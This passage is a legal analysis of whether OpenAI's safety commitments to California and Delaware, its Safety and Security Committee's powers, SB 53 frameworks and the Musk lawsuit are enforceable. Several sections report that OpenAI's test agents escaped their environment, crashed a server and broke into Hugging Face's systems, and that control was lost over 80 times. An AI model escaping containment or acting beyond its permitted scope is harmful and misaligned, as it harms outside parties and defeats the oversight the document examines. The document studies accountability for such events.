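The board formed the committee on 28 May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose projects it would assess (OpenAI 2024). Less than four months later, the board consent of 15 September 2024 gave the committee power to make decisions itself. The board could presumably have withdrawn that power just as quickly, and the memorandum was California's chance to prevent this.

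Paragraph 9 gives the committee "the authorities granted in" that consent. This is a fairly clear example of incorporation by reference, since it uses words of adoption and identifies an existing document by its exact date. The paragraph quotes one of the powers, to oversee and review safety and security processes for "model development and deployment". The committee can therefore review how OpenAI trains and tests a model, even if the model is never released to the public.

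The same paragraph requires a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. The right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". This is an unusual way to define a legal power, because the right's scope depends on what OpenAI was doing in 2025, which few outsiders know. In a dispute, the parties would have to establish that practice from old minutes and emails.

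Paragraph 11 is stronger. Under it, the committee "has and will continue to have" authority to require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee can therefore stop a model it thinks is too dangerous, even if the model passes every test in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The thresholds are in effect a minimum, and management can't weaken the committee's power by loosening them.

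The last sentence of paragraph 11 seems to weaken this protection. The nonprofit must give the attorney general "advance notice" of "any material changes to the SSC's authority", but it doesn't need his permission. If the board may change the committee's authority after giving notice, perhaps it may abolish the power to halt a release in the same way.

OpenAI would argue that a duty to give notice of changes implies that changes are allowed. The attorney general would answer that the words "will continue to have" are meaningless if the board can end the power by sending him a letter. The two sentences fit together best if the power to require safeguards, including a halt, is fixed while the memorandum lasts, and the notice rule covers everything else the 2024 consent gave the committee, as well as any powers the board adds. But the paragraph doesn't make that distinction, and a court could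 decide otherwise.

A comparison with paragraph 1 helps the attorney general. In that paragraph, OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California, but "subject to" the board's ability to advance the mission and its fiduciary duties. News Corporation failed to negotiate this kind of escape clause for its policy on poison pills. Paragraphs 9 and 11 contain no such clause, which suggests that the parties deliberately left the committee's powers without one.

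The rules on membership are looser. Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's, and may attend all the PBC's board and committee meetings as an observer. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, had to be the chair when the restructuring closed, but nothing guarantees that he stays. The other members can be PBC directors, so a majority of the committee could also owe duties to the PBC's stockholders. However, paragraph 8 records that the PBC's certificate requires its directors to consider only the Mission on safety and security issues.

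### Notice without a veto

Paragraph 7 lists six things the PBC can't do without the nonprofit's written approval while the nonprofit holds its Class N shares. They include amending the article that states the PBC's mission, selling the company or its material assets, and giving other shareholders new votes on directors. Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a cut in its own Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.

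If the notice omits a material fact, it doesn't count as filed, and the 21-day period doesn't start. The attorney general can hire experts to review the transaction at the nonprofit's expense. But the memorandum gives him no power to refuse the transaction when the period ends, so he would have to go to court, either under the memorandum or with an ordinary claim that the directors were betraying the charitable purpose.

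The two lists don't match, and safety matters fall into the gaps.

| Change | Must the nonprofit approve it? | What California's attorney general receives |
|---|---|---|
| The PBC's mission | Yes | 21 days' notice |
| The rule that PBC directors consider only the Mission on safety | Yes, if it is in the article on public benefit | 21 days' notice only if this counts as a change to the mission |
| The SSC's authority | The nonprofit's board makes the change | Advance notice, with no set period |
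| The contract giving the SSC its approval right | The nonprofit is a party | A prompt copy of any material amendment |
| The Preparedness Framework | Not on the list | Nothing |
| The OpenAI Charter | Not on the list | Nothing |

The second row is the most surprising. Not For Private Gain considers the rule on safety decisions the most important thing the states obtained, but on a literal reading, OpenAI could delete it from the certificate without telling California in advance, because the rule governs how directors pursue the mission, not the mission itself. The attorney general would have a decent argument that removing the rule changes the mission in substance. Naming the rule in paragraph 19 would have been an easy way to avoid that argument.

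The last two rows cover the documents people usually mean when they ask whether OpenAI's safety policies are binding. The committee may be able to use its approval right to block a weaker framework, and deleting the Charter from the website would breach paragraph 4. But these two paragraphs don't require OpenAI to tell the nonprofit's full board or the attorney general when it rewrites the framework.

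### Whether the PBC is bound

Many of the commitments concern what the PBC will do, but the PBC isn't a party. The memorandum defines the parties as the attorney general and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC signed on the nonprofit's behalf. The memorandum is dated 27 October 2025, the day before the PBC filed its certificate, so it would have been hard for the PBC to sign in its own name.

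A company isn't automatically bound by a contract that someone else made before it existed, but a court can hold that it adopted the contract later, for instance by accepting the benefits. The PBC was able to take its present form because the attorney general decided not to object, and it has carried out some of the terms. The main obstacle to such a holding is paragraph 23, which provides that the memorandum applies "only to the Parties that are expressly made the subject" of it. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this clearly excludes the PBC.

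The attorney general has a safer claim against the nonprofit, which agreed that the PBC would do these things and so breaks its own promise if the PBC doesn't. According to Fortune, the nonprofit holds only 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft. But its Class N shares give it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and a right to remove them, and a court could order it to use those powers.

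Replacing directors is a slow way to stop a dangerous release. The contract behind the committee's approval right matters more for this purpose because the PBC is a party to it, so the nonprofit could sue the PBC directly if it released a model the committee had refused to approve. But nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would be deciding whether to sue a company they run. If they chose not to, the attorney general could challenge that choice as a breach of their duty to the charity. He might win, but probably not before the model was released.

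### Delaware's Statement of No Objection

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published her terms on 28 October 2025. They are numbered differently from California's, but Not For Private Gain has matched nearly every commitment in one document to a counterpart in the other.

| Subject | California | Delaware | Notable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control of the PBC | 2 | 1 | |
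| Mission of both organisations | 3 | 2 | |
| The Charter | 4 | 3 | Delaware's press release describes the PBC as "using" the principles |
| Nonprofit directors' duties | 5 | 4 | |
| Nonprofit approvals | 7 | 5 | |
| Safety decisions | 8 | 6 | |
| The SSC's role, chair and powers | 9 to 11 | 7 to 9 | |
| Risks to teens and others | 12 | 10 | |
| Staff and resources for the nonprofit | 13 | 11 | |
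| Board membership and committees | 14 to 16 | 12 to 14 | |
| Annual reports and regular meetings | 17 and 18 | 15 and 16 | |
| Advance notice | 19 | 17 | Only California must hear about a move of headquarters |
| Experts and directors' training | 20 and 21 | 18 and 19 | |
| Headquarters and charitable assets in California | 1 and 6 | None | California only |

The bigger difference is that California has a signed agreement that specifies a court and a rule on termination, while Delaware has a Statement of No Objection, which, judging by its title, announces the attorney general's decision. The Delaware Department of Justice wrote in a press release that she had "issued" the statement after securing commitments "as a condition".

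OpenAI's arrangement with Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings may still be a contract. Parties can form a contract without calling it one if each gives something in exchange for the other's promise, and OpenAI made commitments in exchange for Jennings not objecting. Delaware's governor called the result a settlement in the title of his announcement, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (Delaware Office of the Governor, 2025), and an agreement in its text. The OpenAI Foundation has referred to "the commitments made in connection with the reviews" by both attorneys general. The governor's wording is weak evidence of a contract, but the Foundation's would make it harder for OpenAI to claim that it had promised Delaware nothing.

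OpenAI's commitments could instead be conditions that it must meet for the non-objection to stand. If OpenAI broke one, Jennings would be free to object. Obsolete reported that both states' non-objections expressly depend on the conditions and that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court, which is equally consistent with a condition and a promise. If a court found no contract, Jennings could try promissory estoppel, as the pension funds did against News Corporation. She would argue that she gave up the chance to block the restructuring because she relied on OpenAI's assurances.

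The Statement is probably best treated as a letter of no objection with unusually detailed promises attached. A court might or might not enforce those promises as a contract, so California's memorandum is the safer basis for a claim about a particular term. Jennings needs no contract to claim that the directors have betrayed the charity's purpose, because Delaware law already makes her the representative of its beneficiaries.

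There is little history to show how Delaware would proceed. The state attorney general's spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, 2025) that state intervention at this level "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals.

### The committee's record

The best evidence that the committee's powers are real is Kolter's testimony, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested two delays. He said it had also held up a model on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company hadn't pushed back.

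Kolter gave this evidence under oath and was in a position to know, and it suggests that the committee does more than approve what management sends it. But he spoke of *requesting* delays, while paragraph 11 gives the committee power to *require* them. If management always agrees to requests, nobody can tell whether it would obey an order it disliked. The public also doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why.

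A harder test came on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later, before the attack on Hugging Face.

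Testing an unreleased model falls within "model development", so these decisions were within the committee's remit. OpenAI has put the committee in charge of overseeing its investigation. Whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in June is not public. If nobody did, its power to halt a model was useless at the moment it was most needed, and the nonprofit's directors would face the same question as Blue Bell's about whether they had arranged to hear of such things. (California's attorney general has since announced an investigation of the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment that critics of the company published a year after the restructuring.)

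### The September 2026 compliance review

Not For Private Gain published its review of both agreements in September 2026, about ten months after the restructuring. It graded OpenAI on twenty commitments.

| Grade | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Charter is online; the SSC has delayed models |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC's contractual approval right; meetings with the attorneys general |
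| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teens and others |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the Mission on safety; resources for the nonprofit; independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second nonprofit-only director; the first annual report |

The coalition had opposed the restructuring and had no reason to be generous, yet it didn't identify any clear breach. In eight cases, however, it presumed compliance because no public information suggested otherwise. Because OpenAI has disclosed so little, it would be a mistake to count those eight as successes.

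The coalition doubted that OpenAI was considering only the Mission on safety matters, mainly because of the Hugging Face attack. This is a reasonable criticism of the company but a weaker legal claim, because paragraph 8 concerns what the PBC's directors may consider, and employees made most of the decisions the coalition describes. To show a breach, an attorney general would need evidence that the directors had weighed profit when they dealt with the tests, or had left such decisions to staff who did.

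The coalition found no sign that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the company they oversee employs thousands of people. *OpenAI Report Card* treats proper staffing of the committee as the nonprofit's duty, but paragraph 13 requires the PBC to supply, free of charge, whatever people and services the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff because the nonprofit never asked for any, the PBC may not have broken its promise, and the fault would lie with the nonprofit's directors.

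Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave some support to that explanation at the Musk trial. He testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit's committee can stop the PBC from releasing a model.

### The October 2026 deadlines

Paragraph 14 required that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one nonprofit director besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee serve only on the nonprofit's board. The two directors OpenAI appointed in July joined both boards. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a researcher who led OpenAI's alignment work from 2017 to 2021, would join its board and the committee. He would attend PBC board meetings only as a non-voting observer. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement about six weeks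 before the deadline, but calls it the bare minimum because nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards.

A very literal reader could still object that Christiano wasn't on the board in October 2025, because California's paragraph refers to "at least one *current* NFP director". But "current" could equally mean serving when the deadline arrives. The Delaware attorney general's summary only requires the nonprofit's board to have at least two directors who don't serve on the PBC's board, and OpenAI has met that requirement. It seems very unlikely that either state would sue to require a longer-serving director who knows less about AI safety.

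Christiano's appointment may matter more for the committee than for the board, because it gives Kolter a colleague with technical expertise and no seat on the PBC's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

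The annual report should have been the main way to do so. Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to publish reports "at least annually" that demonstrate its progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain found in September that none had appeared, and it remains unconfirmed whether the PBC published one by the anniversary on 28 October. This deadline is less strict than the one for the director, because the paragraph names no date. OpenAI could argue that a report on its first year can come out only after the year has ended. A court would probably excuse a delay of a few weeks, but a year with no report at all would clearly breach the paragraph.

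The paragraph sets few requirements for what the report must contain. The coalition has asked OpenAI to explain in the report what counts as a safety and security decision, when the committee has used its powers, and how the company would carry out the stop-and-assist promise. OpenAI could leave out all of this and still claim to have demonstrated progress. California's attorney general doesn't depend on the report, because paragraph 18 gives his office access to members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year and to senior PBC staff every quarter. He may already know the answers, but nothing about those meetings is public.

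## What courts and attorneys general have enforced so far

By early December 2026, no court had decided whether an AI developer's safety policy can be a term of a charitable purpose. The only trial about OpenAI's purpose was decided on a question of timing. When California sued OpenAI over its safety practices, it cited laws that apply to any business. Courts have not ruled on the question partly because very few people can ask them to.

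### Who can enforce a charitable purpose

In both California and Delaware, the attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose, and often nobody else tries. Brown, Lynch and Younger, who are named in the main California cases, were all attorneys general. Outsiders can petition the office, but it can turn them down. In an April 2025 petition about OpenAI, published by the San Francisco Foundation, the petitioners cited a 1999 appeals decision for the claim that the attorney general is "authorized and required" to make sure charitable assets serve their purpose. A court probably wouldn't enforce that duty, because attorneys general have wide discretion over which cases to bring.

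Directors are the main alternative to the attorney general. In *Holt*, the California Supreme Court let the three outvoted trustees sue even though the attorney general had declined to act. The state's Corporations Code now allows suits for breach of a charitable trust by directors, officers, anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and "relators", whom the attorney general authorises to sue. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that a director who sues while in office can continue the case after losing the seat, so a board can't end it by voting the director out.

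Under these rules, Zico Kolter could probably sue his fellow OpenAI directors if he thought they were overriding the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI might object that the California statute covers only corporations formed under California's nonprofit law. Delaware law lets a member of a nonstock corporation sue on its behalf, but under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws the members were the directors, so this gave nobody else the right to sue.

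Traditionally, a donor who gives money to a charity outright can't sue over how the charity spends it, unless the donor reserved that right. Courts have relaxed this rule somewhat. In 2005, for example, a California appeals court let a foundation sue over a $1 million gift it had made, with stated conditions, for a professorship at UCLA.

Courts also sometimes allow suits by people with a special interest in a charity, such as the residents of a charitable home. The group normally has to be small and its interest distinct from the general public's. OpenAI's purpose is to benefit all of humanity, so it's hard to think of a beneficiary with a distinct interest. An engineer who worries about a dangerous model, for example, has much the same stake as everyone else.

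### The trust that Elon Musk alleged

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million and sat on its board until February 2018. He sued in federal court in August 2024, claiming that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached it by moving the nonprofit's staff and technology into a for-profit business.

The alleged trust rested largely on messages from 2015. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), Altman texted Musk to ask for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they should discuss governance, because he didn't want to fund something going in "the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. The defendants argued that none of this was specific enough to create a trust.

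Altman's message is better evidence of a trust than Musk's because Altman described what the money would be for, while Musk raised a concern and asked for a conversation. But even Altman gave only a general aim of safe development and did not mention testing a model or stopping for a rival. The Charter came out more than two years later. A victory for Musk would therefore have supported the view that statements outside the certificate can define a gift's purpose, but it would not have made any particular safety policy part of that purpose.

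### Rulings before the trial

Musk first asked the court to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case was pending. In a later filing, OpenAI (2026) quoted his request that the court stop OpenAI from "abandoning its mission as a safety-first charitable organization". Musk also argued that OpenAI might never get the approval of the attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general said in a friend-of-the-court brief that she was investigating the restructuring, according to Mealey's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move*.

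Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request for a preliminary injunction in March 2025. He had to show more than a possibility of winning, and she thought the evidence on whether his gifts had created a trust was too evenly balanced. The trust question remained open for trial.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide Musk's claim without a trial, arguing that he lacked standing and that there was "no charitable trust for Musk to enforce". She let the claim go to trial the following spring, so she evidently didn't accept either argument as a reason to end the case. But denying the motion required her to decide only that the evidence could support the claim, and she didn't find that a trust existed.

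The judge took a similar approach to whether Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised this defence twice before trial. Both times, she found that the facts were disputed and left the question to the jury.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The jury was advisory, so the judge would make the final decision and could use its findings as guidance. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims from the bench.

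Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. OpenAI argued that any harm came earlier, because Musk had stopped donating directly in 2017 and OpenAI had created its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment removed the caps on investors' profits.

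The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they never considered whether a trust existed or whether anyone had breached it. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the decision was substantive, not technical. He had a point, since the jury rejected Musk's account of when he learned what was happening, but the verdict doesn't clarify what OpenAI's purpose requires. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* also distinguishes timing from purpose, and adds that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules for nonprofits.

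A full verdict might not have clarified much about safety either. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI safety and wouldn't let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said there might one day be a trial over whether AI damages humanity, but "that is not this trial", as Law360 quotes her. Her approach made sense for a dispute about money and corporate structure, but it meant the only court to try a claim about OpenAI's purpose heard very little about whether the company's safety practices served that purpose.

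At trial, Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, tried to trace early gifts into OpenAI's present value and attributed $134 billion of it to Musk's donations. He had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to announce the verdict, so nobody ruled on his method. He was also measuring one donor's share, not working out which assets belong to the 2015 purpose and which to the 2020 one.

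Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but there is no public report that he has filed. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. If he won, the appeals court would probably send the case back for a second trial on whether a trust existed.

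California's attorney general would have more time to sue than Musk did. The state's Government Code gives the office ten years to bring a claim against a charity over this kind of breach, so a claim about the creation of the for-profit arm in 2019 could still be filed in 2028. OpenAI would reply that the attorney general agreed in 2025 not to object to its restructuring. That agreement doesn't obviously cover what directors did years earlier or have done since.

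### California's lawsuit of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in the Superior Court in San Francisco. The case is mainly about the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems over about two and a half days. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

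The caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be fraudulent in this sense if it's likely to deceive the public, even if nobody meant to deceive. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a large number of people. A court can order the defendant to abate a nuisance, meaning to stop it or remove its cause.

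Under the first theory, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state uses the alleged violations as part of its proof that OpenAI misled people. To win on this theory, it doesn't need to show that the board adopted the policies or that they are part of anyone's charitable purpose.

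This is close to treating a policy as evidence, but the wrong is different. In the National Rifle Association case, jurors could consider broken policies when deciding whether the organisation's leaders had failed in their duties to a charity. Here, a court would compare OpenAI's conduct with its public statements. A shareholder-owned developer could face the same claim if it made the same statements, and would mostly avoid it if it made none.

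The caption doesn't mention charity law or the 2025 memorandum. In the opening paragraphs, the state calls OpenAI "a leading artificial intelligence business" and doesn't refer to its mission or the Charter. The state could still argue a breach of charitable trust, because a caption doesn't have to list every legal theory, and a violation of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

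Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state is seeking monetary damages. The complaint's title refers to civil penalties, which punish a defendant and don't compensate victims. The state also wants an order to stop the dangerous activities. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has found.

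A court order could do more to keep OpenAI's policies in force than the penalties would. If the court told OpenAI to monitor every test of a dangerous model, the company would be in contempt if it stopped, even if a later board disagreed with the rule. The Cooper Union's trustees ended up in a similar position over free tuition. But the duty would come from the court and would last only as long as the order did.

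### Why the state may have chosen these laws

The simplest explanation for the state's nuisance claims is that they fit what happened. OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders, and the state argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments. Nuisance law deals with this kind of harm. Charity law fits less naturally because it mainly concerns whether directors are using a charity's assets for its purpose.

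The Florida Attorney General also relied on consumer protection and public nuisance law when suing in June 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users. In August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack under section 8-19-9 of the state code, part of its deceptive trade practices law. Neither state negotiated the restructuring, so neither had a memorandum to enforce. Their use of the same kind of law as Bonta suggests that it is a standard tool for these cases, so his choice may not need a special explanation.

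A state can involve the nonprofit without making a claim about its charitable purpose, as Alabama did when it subpoenaed the Foundation and OpenAI's board members along with the company. Bonta's decision to sue the Foundation as well as the company is therefore weak evidence of such a claim.

The state may also have lacked the evidence for a charity case, which would have required showing what the directors knew, probably from board minutes and the SSC's records. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the complaint is accurate, the state might have struggled to show what the board did, even though it could describe the agents' actions in detail.

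A claim under the memorandum would also have been difficult, because its term on safety decisions covers directors rather than employees and the PBC never signed it. There may be a political reason too. California's Attorney General said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", and a lawsuit under the memorandum would invite people to ask why those concessions had failed. This is speculation, and the practical problems are enough to explain the choice.

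Bonta appears to accept that safety is part of OpenAI's charitable purpose. In September 2025, he and Delaware's attorney general told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required safe deployment. He may still doubt that any particular policy is a term of that purpose, but the lawsuit is poor evidence either way, because he had an easier route that didn't depend on whether such policies are binding.

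Bonta may be keeping a charity claim for later. The Economic Security Project describes a letter in which a coalition asked him to evaluate whether the OpenAI Foundation was keeping to the memorandum, ahead of OpenAI's planned stock market listing. When he opened his investigation of the attack in September 2026, he said he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He didn't list charity law, but he had little reason to, since most AI companies aren't charities. If he brings a second case about the same events, OpenAI will probably object that he should have raised all his claims in the first.

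### Delaware's subpoena

Delaware has gone less far. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that the state's Department of Justice had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a year after approving its restructuring. Such a subpoena is a demand for information, not an accusation that OpenAI broke the law, and Delaware could close the investigation without suing.

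The legal power behind the subpoena matters more in Delaware than it would in Alabama, because Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit. The subpoena alone doesn't show which power she is using. If it is her authority over charities, she can investigate whether the directors protected the mission and whether OpenAI kept the commitments in her Statement of No Objection. If it is consumer protection law, her investigation is more like California's.

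Either way, she could obtain some of the evidence that outsiders lack. The most useful would be the board's 2024 consent on the SSC's powers and any warnings the committee received before the attack. If those records showed the directors knew the test environment was unsafe and ignored the danger, she could bring a claim under *Oberly* without proving that any policy was part of the charitable purpose. If they showed employees never told the committee, she would need an oversight claim like the one against Blue Bell's directors.

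### SB 53 and penalties for breaking a published framework

California has also made some safety policies enforceable by statute. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most fully to companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. As enacted, it requires them to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

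Under SB 53, the developer can still change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 works rather like the floating clause in a certificate of incorporation, except that the board can't remove the duty, because the legislature imposed it.

This gives developers a reason to promise less in the document they can be penalized for violating. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework when it published the separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version of the old one and identifies four main differences.

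| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with critical capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyber operations or AI research | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties to evaluate models and test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging threats, thresholds and safeguards | No such responsibility |
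| Models that OpenAI uses internally | Covered | Largely not covered |

The first difference is probably the most important. OpenAI could lose months of work and its lead over competitors if it stopped development under the Preparedness Framework. By leaving the commitment to stop out of the Frontier Governance Framework, it avoided a statutory penalty for breaking it. The coalition sees the omissions as a reason to doubt OpenAI's commitment to the stricter practices. But they may only show caution about legal liability, because OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework in force and paused some training when its Astra model approached critical cyber capability.

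OpenAI may still face some liability for its older document, the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the older document seems to meet that definition. An attorney general could argue that OpenAI has two frameworks and must follow both. OpenAI would answer that the law requires one framework and that it has identified which one. OpenAI's reading is probably better, since a developer could otherwise face penalties for every internal document about serious risks.

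A separate rule in SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If OpenAI told the public that it was following the Preparedness Framework when it knew it wasn't, the attorney general might use this rule even if violating the framework itself carried no penalty.

The last row of the table matters for the Hugging Face attack because the agents were running on unreleased models. But some of SB 53's rules may not apply to the attack because of how the law defines its terms. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack apparently caused neither.

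SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address catastrophic risks from models the developer uses internally, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. If OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has too little on these risks, the attorney general could claim that the framework itself is inadequate. That would be a different case from one claiming that OpenAI violated the framework, and OpenAI could fix the problem for the future by publishing a better version.

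The size of the penalty also limits what the law can do. Law360 put OpenAI's value at around $852 billion in May 2026, so even a hundred violations at the maximum rate would cost the company about 0.01% of its value. A company might reasonably care more about the publicity, or about giving an attorney general proof that its directors had ignored a safeguard. Charity law, by contrast, lets a court remove those directors, but only after someone shows that they broke a duty to the charity.
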